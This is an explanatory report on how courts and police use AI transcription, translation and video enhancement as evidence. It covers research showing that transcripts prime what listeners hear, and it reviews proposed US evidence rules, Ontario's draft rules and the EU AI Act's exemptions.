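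Contractors produce Crown Court transcripts. The Ministry of Justice is studying whether Justice Transcribe could meet the required accuracy standard at lower cost, partly so that victims can read what happened in their cases when they feel ready. In September 2025 the then Lord Chancellor told a parliamentary committee that accuracy "is the problem at the moment", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Hamwee contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

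Justice AI Unit's *AI Action Plan Explorer* says that judges across the Immigration and Asylum Chamber already use a version of the tool, Judicial Transcribe, to turn spoken evidence, arguments and decisions into structured case notes. The government's standard transparency record for it is still listed as pending. Lawyers want similar help, and Rose (2026), in *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*, reports that a Crown Court judge let six barristers record a case instead of taking notes by hand, and called this "something of a leap into uncharted territory".

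In India, the Kerala High Court directed trial courts to use a speech-recognition tool, Adalat AI, to take down witness testimony from November 2025. The software's transcript is the official record of the evidence rather than an aid to it. Mistakes are easier to correct than in a transcript of a covert recording, because the witness is still in the room and Indian criminal procedure requires the court to read the testimony back for the witness to correct. That check depends on the witness listening closely, but it happens within hours, while people still remember what was said.

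### The House of Lords inquiry

English criminal courts have long relied on written records instead of audio. In 2025 the House of Lords Public Services Committee opened an inquiry into how police prepare transcripts and how courts use them. The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) contains the testimony three linguists gave that September.

Police interviews with suspects are recorded, but juries often don't hear the recordings. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, explained that the prosecutor usually reads the suspect's answers aloud from extracts of a police transcript, while an officer, who may not have conducted the interview, reads the questions. Lord Blencathra, who introduced tape recording rules as a minister in the 1990s, had assumed courts would play the tapes and was "horrified" to learn otherwise.

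Haworth could find no good reason for the practice, and suspects it survives from when cassettes were hard to play in old courtrooms. The practice changes the evidence even if every word is right, because jurors hear the prosecutor's tone and pauses instead of the suspect's. If the prosecutor reads a hesitant "I suppose so" firmly, jurors might judge the suspect differently.

All three linguists favored playing the recording. Helen Fraser would also keep the transcript, since a reliable one helps listeners as subtitles do. But jurors cannot always hear a recording well enough in court. Lord Bradley recalled serving on a jury that could not hear a child's recorded evidence, so the court adjourned and gave the jurors a transcript to read. James Tompkinson, another of the linguists, warned that jurors may be unable to hear words that a transcriber heard easily through good headphones.

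In written evidence, Harrington told the committee that several police forces were exploring ASR for body-camera footage and emergency calls, and that some evidence-storage systems offer a transcript at the click of a button. An unreliable transcript could influence officers from the start of an investigation. Harrington sees no place for AI in transcribing poor-quality recordings, but thinks it could provide a first draft for clearer ones, such as police interviews. Experts can transcribe poor recordings instead, but they may need 60 to 100 times the length of the recording, or one to two working weeks or more for a single hour of audio.

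The Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025) records that the committee wrote to the policing minister, Sarah Jones, on December 2, 2025, and that she replied on February 10, 2026. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) describes a later, broader inquiry, announced on November 25, into whether police technology delivers the benefits that forces expect. It mentions AI note-taking and transcription among the technology's uses.

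### When the recording is gone

A false summary does less damage if someone can check it against the recording. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a legal charity, that some tools social workers use delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had found a summary stating that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts when they had not.

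In a family court, such a statement could help to justify taking a child into care. If the parent denies making it after the audio is gone, the judge has only the parent's word, the social worker's memory and a document that may have caused the dispute. A transcript would help only if the error arose in the summary. Lefley also sees a danger that people will falsely deny accurate records because they know nobody can prove them wrong.

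Deletion also prevents auditors from measuring how often the tool fails, because they need the audio to find the errors. It rules out transcribing the recording again with better software, and loses the pauses, tone and overlapping speech that the transcript left out. Reasons to delete some recordings include the intimate details they hold about people who may never go to court, and the cost of storage. JUSTICE accepts this and wants judges, social workers and affected families to help set the rules. Lefley notes that in criminal cases the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it.

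Keeping the recording is not enough if nobody plays it. A detective may choose which lead to follow from a summary, and a prosecutor may decide on a charge from a police report. If the defendant then pleads guilty, no jury will hear the recording. In the example of *no lo maté*, the recording would still contain the denial, but a lawyer who read "The man admitted killing the victim" might see no reason to play it.

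## Whether human review catches the errors

The usual safeguard against such errors is human review of the output. Police officers sign AI-drafted reports, probation officers read AI-generated summaries, and lawyers and judges play disputed recordings while following a transcript. Reading a transcript while listening changes what a person hears, which prevents an independent check. A reviewer can avoid this problem by writing down the words before seeing any transcript.

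### Why reading along is not an independent check

Listeners understand speech by combining its sounds, without noticing, with cues from the speaker's rhythm and face, the topic, and their expectations of what is coming next, as Fraser and Loakes (2020) explain in *Acoustic injustice*. They can't recognize speech one sound at a time and join the sounds into words, as most people assume they do, because speech is a continuous stream without gaps between words and each sound changes with its neighbors. A word cut out of a clear conversation is typically unintelligible when played alone. "Wreck a nice beach" fits the sounds of "recognize speech" equally well, but hardly anyone hears it.

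These expectations are usually right. When they are wrong in a conversation, the speaker can correct the listener, but the speakers in a covert recording can't correct someone who listens to it later.

A transcript influences what a listener hears, much as expectations about likely words influence a speech recognizer's output. Suppose the sound in the bar video fits "I'll arm you" twice as well as "I'll harm you", but the listener has read "I'll harm you" in a transcript and assumes that transcripts are right nine times in ten. The transcript gives odds of 9 to 1 for "harm", and the sound reduces them only to 9 to 2. The listener hears "harm" and concludes that the recording confirms the transcript, even though the sound alone favored "arm" and the listener heard "harm" only because of the transcript.

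The listener cannot tell from the experience that this has happened. *Why "Ad Hoc Experts" Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio* (French and Fraser, 2018), by two specialists in forensic speech, cites decades of research in which listeners' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Experiments with context and transcripts

*Contextual Biases in the Interpretation of Auditory Evidence* (Lange, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) tested the effects of context and transcripts. As Neil, Higham and Fox (2020) describe the design in *Can You Trust What You Hear?*, people wrote down harmless speech from distorted recordings. Some believed it came from a criminal trial, others believed it came from job interviews, and the rest had no information. Those who expected a criminal case misheard harmless words as incriminating ones, such as hearing "muddy" as "bloody". In a second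 experiment, people who had first seen someone else's faulty transcript repeated its errors in their own.

Lange and colleagues also found that people with a transcript misjudged how poor the recording was. A lawyer who has read the transcript may therefore sincerely tell a judge that the audio is clear enough for a jury.

In a doctoral thesis in psychology, *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence*, Giroux (2022) measured how the effect grows as the sound gets worse. Participants listened to innocuous statements at three levels of audio quality. One group had no context, another learned that the speakers were criminal suspects, and a third received transcripts with incriminating errors. The table shows the share of statements that each group misheard as incriminating.

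| Recording | No context | Told the speakers were suspects | Incriminating transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| Slightly degraded | 19% | 29% | 44% |
| Moderately degraded | 15% | 27% | 57% |

The transcript did the most harm on the worst recordings, which are also the ones courts most need transcribed. It had some effect even on clear speech. People with transcripts also wrote down the moderately degraded statements about 25 percent faster than people with no context. Giroux suggests that listeners mistake this ease for a sign that they have heard correctly. The difference in speed explained only part of the transcript's effect, and some of it may have come from remembering or copying the transcript.

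Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, used a recording of David Bain's 1994 call to New Zealand's emergency services, in which he reported finding his family murdered. A court convicted him of the murders a year later. While digitizing the call for a retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he was wrong, although they disagreed about what the sounds were.

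Fifty students listened to the passage in three rounds, replaying it as often as they liked in each. In the first round, the researchers suggested nothing about its content. None of the students heard the officer's phrase, about a third heard "I can't breathe", and 38 percent heard no words at all. The researchers then told half the students that "some people think they hear" the officer's phrase. About half of that group accepted it, nearly all with confidence. When the researchers next suggested "I can't breathe", all but one of those who had accepted the officer's phrase changed their minds.

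The other group received the suggestions in the opposite order. Eighty-four percent accepted "I can't breathe", but about half of the group then switched to "I shot the prick". The two phrases have few sounds in common, so people were doing more than resolving a doubtful consonant. The result also counts against giving jurors two competing transcripts and expecting them to choose the better one. Only 68 percent of the students who had already seen the officer's phrase accepted the more plausible alternative.

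This was a small study, but the students had advantages that jurors lack. They knew that the experiment was about perception, most had studied some linguistics, and they had heard the passage once without any suggestion of what it said. They also learned nothing about the murders from the experiment.

Neil and colleagues tested memory as well as hearing. They filmed two mock police interviews, covered the sound with static, and showed them to 84 people, who saw accurate subtitles, no subtitles, or subtitles that made five key sentences more incriminating. For example, "I went to grab him" became "I went to stab him". They then told those who had seen subtitles to disregard them and rely on the audio. When asked for the key words, people who had seen the false subtitles still gave the incriminating word 54 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people who had seen no subtitles.

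These participants also had trouble spotting the errors. They reported a mismatch between sound and subtitles for 27 percent of the key sentences, compared with 20 percent for people with accurate subtitles, and the difference was not statistically significant. But accurate subtitles raised correct recall from 11 to 59 percent, so a court that withheld every transcript would lose a good deal of real evidence.

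None of these experiments used AI-enhanced video. The closest is by Neil and colleagues, who made the picture grainy in half of their videos to see whether people would trust a clear picture more and so give more weight to the words. Picture quality had no significant effect on how incriminating people found the interviews, although the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. But the researchers degraded the picture with static rather than sharpening it with software, and the disputed facts were spoken words, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would notice a false blade in an enhanced video, or whether a sharper picture would make them more confident about it.

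### Checking a machine's transcript

In all these experiments, researchers chose the false words or knew in advance what they would be. Someone who corrects an ASR transcript has to find errors that could be anywhere. Harrington and James Tompkinson presented their pilot study of this task, which used interview recordings, at a conference in July 2026. Harrington and colleagues report that reviewers missed errors even though the audio was good, and that fewer than half corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. They do not say how many people took part, so the result is only a first indication, but it is worrying because a wrong pronoun can attribute an act to the wrong person.

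Training may not prevent reviewers from missing errors. Harrington and colleagues corrected the software's output in turn and still missed errors at first. They concluded that their extensive phonetic training had not necessarily protected them from priming.

Adding reviewers probably helps less than one might hope, because they all read the same transcript, and an error that looks and sounds right to the first reviewer will probably look and sound right to the others. If three reviewers each caught half the errors independently, only one error in eight would remain, but more would remain if they tended to miss the same ones.

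Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when the output is mostly correct. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about software that drafts doctors' notes from recorded consultations. If the notes usually seem good enough, review may become more cursory, especially when an employer bought the software to save time. The tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. Doctors also often check the draft later from memory, perhaps after several similar consultations, and omissions are hard to notice in fluent text.

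Preston and colleagues cite research across industries suggesting that neither training people nor holding them accountable is a workable remedy for automation bias. If so, an officer's signature on an AI-drafted report shows who is responsible for it but is weak evidence that it is accurate. Their paper is a commentary rather than an experiment, and it concerns doctors' notes, which differ from police transcripts. An officer who expects a defense lawyer to challenge a report may check it more carefully.

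Nobody yet knows whether machine transcripts prime listeners more or less than human ones. In November 2026, Harrington and colleagues still listed as future research the more basic question of whether ASR transcripts significantly prime listeners. Machine transcripts might prime listeners less, because about half of the substitutions in that study made no sense and listeners can easily reject nonsense. Software that receives only the audio also has no information about whom the police suspect, so its errors should favor the prosecution less often than a detective's do. But readers may trust software because it seems neutral, and its errors that do make sense could prime them just as a detective's would.

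### "Ad hoc experts" and directions to jurors

Australian courts faced the same problem with human transcribers long before they had to consider ASR. In New South Wales, detectives can provide transcripts as "ad hoc experts" under section 79 of the Evidence Act 1995, which covers opinions based on specialized knowledge. They supposedly gain this knowledge by playing a recording many times, but Fraser and Loakes object that "it is quite possible to be wrong every time".

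The defense is supposed to check the transcript, and the judge listens to the recording if the parties can't agree. As a last safeguard, the judge tells jurors that the recording is the evidence, and that they should listen carefully and use the transcript only as an aid. American judges give similar directions for recordings in English.

French and Fraser argue that each of these safeguards fails for the same reason. Detectives make out more than other people because they know the case, not because they have listened longer. Some of what they know may be wrong or inadmissible, but it can still reach the jury through the transcript. The transcript then primes the defense lawyer, the judge and the jurors. If the defense hires an expert who thinks the words can't be recovered, the jury hears this opinion only after that priming. French and Fraser compare such a recording to a smudged fingerprint.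 When experts find a print inconclusive, courts don't ask a detective whose it is and leave the jury to decide.

French testified in the 1990s in support of using police transcripts. He changed his mind partly because he repeatedly encountered cases in which police had offered courts highly incriminating transcripts that were demonstrably wrong.

### Do adversarial testing and jury directions suffice?

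Defenders of the current system can point to errors it caught. In one British example, a police transcript quoted a suspect as saying "shot a man to kill", but expert analysis showed that the words were "showed the man the ticket". In an American murder case that Neil and colleagues describe, prosecutors relied on a transcript in which Kathy Carpenter told an emergency operator that she "saw blood on her forehead". Carpenter had said she never looked under the sheet that covered the victim, so the remark seemed to reveal guilty knowledge. The defense used the audio to show that the word was "headboard". In the Bain case, the New Zealand courts removed the four disputed seconds before the retrial, and the jury found Bain not guilty.

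Lawyers on opposing sides also have different expectations. Unlike an outside reviewer, a defendant who took part in the conversation may remember what was said.

These cases show that the system can work once someone suspects an error. They don't show how often errors go unnoticed, because an error that both sides accept never becomes a dispute. French and Fraser cite misleading transcripts that passed every check and reached the jury. Even disputing a transcript may not keep it from the jury. According to *The Eastman transcripts* (2024), experts on both sides of a 1995 Australian trial found serious problems with the police transcripts, but the judge still let the jury use them. The experts' opinions came only as later commentary.

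The best evidence for jury directions comes from another of Giroux's experiments. Students heard 48 degraded statements while reading transcripts with incriminating errors, then listened again without the transcripts and wrote down what they heard. Some had first read Canada's model direction, which tells jurors to go by what they hear if it differs from the transcript. Students misheard 33 percent of the statements in an incriminating way without the direction and 24 percent with it, compared with 26 percent in a group that never saw a transcript. The direction therefore appeared to remove the transcript's effect.

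Other students listened again after a week instead of immediately. Their rates were 26 percent without the direction and 24 percent with it, so the transcript's effect had largely faded. This gives some support to taking transcripts back before jurors deliberate.

These results come from 409 students, a much larger sample than Fraser and Kinoshita's, and show that directions can work. But a week is long enough to forget 48 unconnected sentences that nobody mentions again. A trial may depend on one sentence, which lawyers repeat from opening to closing speeches. Jurors also deliberate together, so one who remembers the transcript can remind the rest. The students who benefited from the direction listened again without the transcript, whereas jurors often read it as the recording plays.

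Experiments that more closely resemble a trial give less encouraging results. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, played the Bain call to 190 people, told them the story of the murders, and asked for a verdict. Many heard the officer's phrase once someone had suggested it, and the impression persisted even after they received evidence that it was wrong. The researchers concluded that a caution from the judge was unlikely to overcome the effect, though they did not compare different cautions as Giroux later did. In a second experiment by Neil and colleagues, warnings helped only some participants when given before the recording and had no effect when given after it. A judge who intends to give a direction should therefore do so before the jury sees the transcript.

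Directions to jurors also do not help the lawyers and judges who decide whether jurors see a transcript. French and Fraser propose that trained transcribers, isolated from the investigation, first listen with as little information as possible, then receive reliable background facts in stages and record how each one changes the transcript. The record would show which words a transcriber heard before anyone suggested them. The process would be slow, since an expert may need a week or more for one hour of poor audio.

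## How evidence rules and AI laws classify these tools

French and Fraser's proposal would change how people make transcripts, but rulemakers have concentrated on what courts may admit and what vendors may sell. In the US, Canada and the European Union, they have drafted or passed AI rules aimed mostly at software that gives an opinion, such as a face-matching program, and at deepfakes, which are recordings faked with AI. Upscaled frames, machine transcripts and machine translations don't fit either category well, because the software doesn't appear to give an opinion and the lawyer who uses it may be open about using it.

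### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on AI to show that the AI is reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert, for example through a technician who merely "pressed the button" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap.

In May 2025, its members voted 8 to 1 for publication, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. The version released for public comment that August applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same content would have been expert testimony from a human witness. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

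The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's May 2026 agenda book. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the term, taken literally, would cover a computer printout. Trial lawyers objected in the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). According to Proskauer's summary, they feared that surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit, would have to meet a higher standard.

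Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That wording fits a face match. A transcript is arguably a conclusion about which words someone spoke, but a lawyer could easily deny that a sharpened picture is a conclusion.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover products of "artificial intelligence". Under the redraft, a party would have to give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. The redraft also replaced the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that judges can accept without proof.

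The committee then decided to consult technology experts before seeking another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes at that meeting but reports no vote. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Rule 707 is still a draft, so it does not bind any court.

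### Would Rule 707 cover a frame, a transcript or a translation?

Suppose prosecutors in the bar case offer an upscaled frame, a machine transcript of the English and a machine translation of the Spanish through the detective who ran the programs. The redraft would apply to an item only if Rule 702 would govern the same content from a human witness and the item was a product of AI as the redraft defines it.

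The translation passes the expert-testimony test most easily. Translating Spanish takes knowledge that most jurors lack, and Federal Rule 604 already requires a courtroom interpreter to be qualified.

The transcript is harder to classify. An English transcript is usually thought to involve no expertise, because any juror can hear the words as well as the transcriber can. If the recording is indistinct, a phonetician's transcript would be expert testimony. But Rule 701 allows lay witnesses to give opinions that don't depend on specialized knowledge, and prosecutors could argue that it allows a detective who knew the speakers' voices to testify to the words. If a judge agreed, Rule 702 would not govern the detective's version, so Rule 707 would not govern the software's, even though transcripts of indistinct recordings are the most doubtful.

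No witness can testify to a picture, so a judge would have to decide what kind of human work the upscaled frame resembles. Rule 702 should apply if the frame is like an artist's redrawing of a blurred hand with a sharp object in it, because the drawing expresses an opinion about what was there. It probably doesn't apply if the frame is more like a larger print made by a technician. McCullough applied Washington's version of Rule 702 in *Puloka*, but the California court in *Saibu* doubted that Photoshop enhancement was a scientific technique.

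Another difficulty is the redraft's definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 federal statute and describes a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". In everyday English a prediction concerns the future, so a lawyer could argue that an upscaler makes none. Engineers use the word for any estimate of an unknown value, and in that sense an upscaler predicts pixels and a speech recognizer predicts words. The committee's draft note supports the engineers' usage, since it describes AI as making predictions or drawing inferences from existing data. The phrase "influencing real or virtual environments" still fits a self-driving car better than transcription software.

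A broad reading of the definition might also cover bicubic interpolation, since it too estimates missing pixels. However, the draft note quotes the statute's further description of systems that form models from what they perceive and draw inferences from those models. A judge could rely on that passage to exclude interpolation, which has no trained model.

Rule 707 also applies only to evidence, so a lawyer who offered the sharpened clip or the English transcript as an illustrative aid would avoid both the reliability test and the notice requirement. As drafted, Rule 707 would therefore cover most machine translations, some upscaled frames and few English transcripts.

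Where it did apply, it could do a lot of good. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. An error rate that a vendor measured on people reading aloud would not be enough for a recording made by a device in a bag. Judges would also consider whether the training data represents the people involved, which records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access.

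The note also says that a judge should usually find a method unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, although validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome this. The exception is sensible for speech recognition because researchers can measure how often a network gets words wrong on similar recordings, even if nobody can trace exactly why it produced "harm" instead of "arm".

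### Does evidence law need a new rule?

According to Proskauer, the Justice Department thinks Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and Rule 707 addresses a speculative problem. *Puloka* gives this view some support, since McCullough excluded the enhanced video under decades-old rules. But the prosecution in that case objected and brought a strong expert, and the opposing side may not do that when an investigator plays a sharpened clip for a jury.

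The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. NACDL (2026), the main organization of criminal defense lawyers, nonetheless urged a pause because technology is changing so quickly and the rule could affect life and liberty. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Roth answered a similar objection, that the rule would help parties introduce AI evidence without an expert, by writing that "the status quo already allows this".

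Some commenters wanted the rule to require an expert in every case. Unlike software, an expert can answer questions about settings, discarded versions and known failures. But experts cost money, and Proskauer reports a concern that the rule would favor parties with unlimited resources. A defendant may be the one who needs the enhanced video, as Puloka did. Requiring an expert also doesn't guarantee an explanation, since the dentist in *Swinton* could not explain the overlays. A good validation study may be better evidence than a confident witness, so the redraft's exception for other proof seems right, though "exceptional circumstances" may make it too narrow.

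The New York City bar, again according to Proskauer, would put the requirements into the existing rules on pretrial discovery. This would suit these tools because a defense lawyer who receives the source recording, the settings and every version the examiner made can test an enhancement whether the prosecution calls it evidence or an aid. But discovery rules alone would not give judges a standard for excluding a bad enhancement.

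### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School would instead extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. A police officer generally can't testify that a neighbor named the defendant as the killer, because the neighbor isn't there to answer questions. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so no rule squarely prevents the officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit AI statements through exceptions, as they do human statements.

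This works quite naturally for a machine transcript. If one of the men outside the bar shouted a threat, the federal rules allow prosecutors to use the words against him. But the transcript would be a second statement, by the software, that he shouted those words, and it would need its own exception. A jail that automatically transcribes every call might invoke the exception for an organization's routine records, which a judge can refuse if the way the record was prepared suggests that it is untrustworthy. A general exception also covers statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and it already requires notice.

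Courts have dealt with this second layer before, because a human interpreter also makes a statement about what someone else said. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the Ninth Circuit explained when a court can treat an interpreter as a mere conduit and the English as the speaker's own words. Judges consider who supplied the interpreter, any motive to distort, the interpreter's skill, and whether people's later actions were consistent with the translation. Software has no motive, but a judge could usefully ask how well it handles whispered slang and whether the rest of the conversation makes sense.

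Hearsay law works less well for pictures. Courts don't treat a photograph as a statement because it doesn't assert anything, and a lawyer would say the same of an upscaled frame. It would stretch the idea of a statement a long way to say that the software has in effect asserted that there was a blade in the hand. Bellin's change would therefore help most with transcripts, translations and summaries.

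The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is weaker than it seems, because several hearsay exceptions admit the words of people who are dead or missing when there is another reason to trust them. Judges would have to decide what justifies trusting software's output, and error rates are the obvious candidate.

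### Draft Rule 901(c) and openly enhanced recordings

The committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), for deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 usually sets. Testimony from someone who was there would not ordinarily be enough.

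This rule offers little protection against an enhancement that its user has disclosed. Suppose prosecutors say that a clip is the bystander's video after processing in an AI upscaler. That description is accurate, so the clip is authentic in the legal sense even if the software added the knife. The defense could easily satisfy the first step, since everyone agrees that a generative model made some of the pixels. Prosecutors could then satisfy the second by proving that the clip came from the named video and the named program, without having to prove that the knife was real.

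The rule would be more useful if someone passed off an enhanced clip as the source recording. Even then, it could miss some software, because its definition of generative AI covers systems that imitate the characteristics of input data to create synthetic content. A noise-removal mask can change a word, and an upscaler trained to minimize average error can change an edge, but neither clearly fits that definition. The committee planned to ask experts whether the rule should cover all AI.

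In a memo that Brinsa describes, the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, listed facts that might support a claim of fabrication, including unusual metadata, unexplained edits or compression artifacts, a missing native file, and known use of generative AI tools. Honest enhancement often leaves the same signs, so a clip that someone has sharpened, exported and shared without the original could look suspicious on several counts. Many phones also process pictures before saving them, so an opponent might call ordinary footage partly fabricated.

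The committee has so far held this rule back because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges and received 931 responses. Fifteen judges said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, a figure also reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). We can learn little from this about how often parties use enhancement. A lawyer who thinks an upscaler has changed a gun might not call the video a deepfake, and the survey could not count errors that nobody noticed.

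### The AI victim in *State v. Horcasitas*

In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated Gabriel Horcasitas's sentence because of an AI video. Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation. At the 2025 sentencing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed Horcasitas in words written by Pelkey's sister.

The ruling concerns a different kind of material from AI-enhanced recordings, though lawyers may be tempted to cite it against them. There was no recording of Pelkey speaking those words, so nobody could check whether the software had preserved the meaning of an original. The family used his likeness to express what they believed he would have said. The case is also a poor guide to what a jury may see at trial, because American courts generally don't apply the ordinary evidence rules at sentencing.

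An enhanced recording at least begins with something a camera or microphone captured. To rely on *Horcasitas*, a lawyer would have to show that the disputed part of the recording, such as a blade or a consonant, came from the model rather than the scene.

### Ontario's draft civil rules

Ontario's draft rules classify AI evidence by whether the party admits using AI. A subcommittee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the Ontario Court of Appeal proposed four changes in July 2025, according to Wong's *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025) supported dedicated rules, while a Toronto lawyers' organization worried about how they would interact with existing guidelines and a wider reform of civil procedure. The subcommittee then heavily amended the draft and sent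 it to the attorney general. Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

The draft covers acknowledged AI evidence that a system produced "in whole or in part". That wording seems broad enough to cover an upscaled frame, a transcript and a translation, and Wilbur mentions no requirement that the output resemble expert testimony. A judge could order the party to identify the system, its training data and its inputs, and to provide evidence that it is valid and reliable. Lauwers's group is also concerned about discriminatory bias, which could matter for a speech recognizer that makes more errors with some accents.

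Lawyers would not automatically have to disclose their prompts, because prompts can reveal legal strategy, but Lauwers warns that a judge may reject the evidence if they don't. This is a reasonable compromise for translation, since what an analyst tells a model about the speakers can change the English translation.

The rules would make undisclosed AI-generated material presumptively inadmissible. This would give lawyers a strong reason to disclose an enhancement, but some won't know that a recording was enhanced, because a phone or an evidence-storage system can apply AI automatically. The rules would cover only civil cases, so they would not apply to the stabbing trial.

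The Ontario Energy Board has taken nearly the opposite approach to transcription. It requires parties to disclose generative AI in their filings, but Mondaq's *OEB updates rules to address generative AI in regulatory filings* quotes a definition that leaves out programs that follow "pre-determined instructions" for tasks such as speech-to-text. Most people filing a machine transcript would probably conclude that this exclusion applies, although a strict reader could say it doesn't, because modern speech recognizers rely on trained models rather than fixed instructions.

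### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the sale and use of AI systems rather than the admission of evidence. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and state how accurate the systems are. Annex III lists the high-risk uses.

The law-enforcement entry includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A program that estimates whether a video is fake probably falls within it. Upscalers and most transcription and translation software probably don't, because they produce a new version of the evidence without evaluating it. The Act may therefore impose strict duties on programs that check recordings but not on programs that change them.

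The entry on justice covers systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law. Software that translates a witness's statement for a judge could plausibly count, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system qualifies if its provider intends it for any of four kinds of task, including narrow procedural tasks, improving the result of work that a person has already completed, and preparing for an assessment. A system that profiles people can't be exempted.

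Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples of preparatory tasks, including indexing, searching, "text and speech processing", and the translation of initial documents. According to the recital, the risk that the output could pose to the assessment that follows is "very low" because the tasks are preparatory.

This is the clearest legal statement of the assumption that assistive processing carries little risk. The assumption is reasonable when an investigator uses rough translations to find the ten relevant files among a thousand and then has a person translate those ten. It is much less reasonable when the judge can read only the machine's English. A translation that turns *no lo maté* ("I didn't kill him") into "No, I killed him" is made before the judge assesses the evidence, but it could decide the outcome.

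The Act's exemption can be read more narrowly. The recital refers to "initial" documents and tasks that are "only" preparatory, which suggests that the exemption covers early sorting and not the final exhibit. It also describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance of a decision, which is not true of a court translation on which the verdict depends. However, under Article 6(3) the exemption applies when any one of the four conditions is met, so a vendor could argue that a preparatory purpose is enough.

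The provider also makes the first judgment about whether its system is exempt. Under Article 6(4), a provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and show them to regulators on request. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a company that sells an upscaler to filmmakers has no reason to consider what a detective might do with it. Article 25 partly addresses this by making a user who changes a system's purpose responsible as its provider, but only if the new use is high-risk.

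Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until February 2026 to issue guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and other uses. Guidelines can help vendors and courts interpret the exemption, but they can't amend it. The most useful example for courts would distinguish a translation that helps someone find evidence from one that becomes evidence. There is now more time to settle the point because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

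Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. It exempts systems that perform an "assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input "or the semantics thereof". The second exemption depends partly on whether the meaning changes, so an upscaled image would need no mark if the software had only smoothed a sleeve, but would need one if it had put a knife in someone's hand. The Act doesn't specify how a provider should determine which kind of change its software has made. The marking duty also doesn't apply where the law authorizes a system's use to investigate or prosecute crimes.

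## How meaning preservation could be tested

The EU's marking exemption depends partly on whether software has changed the meaning of its input, and a judge who rules on a sharpened frame or a machine transcript faces much the same question. That question is easier to answer for one fact than for a whole recording. The stabbing trial might depend on whether the accused man held a knife or a phone, or whether he shouted "I'll arm you" or "I'll harm you". A useful test measures how often the software gets that detail wrong in similar recordings.

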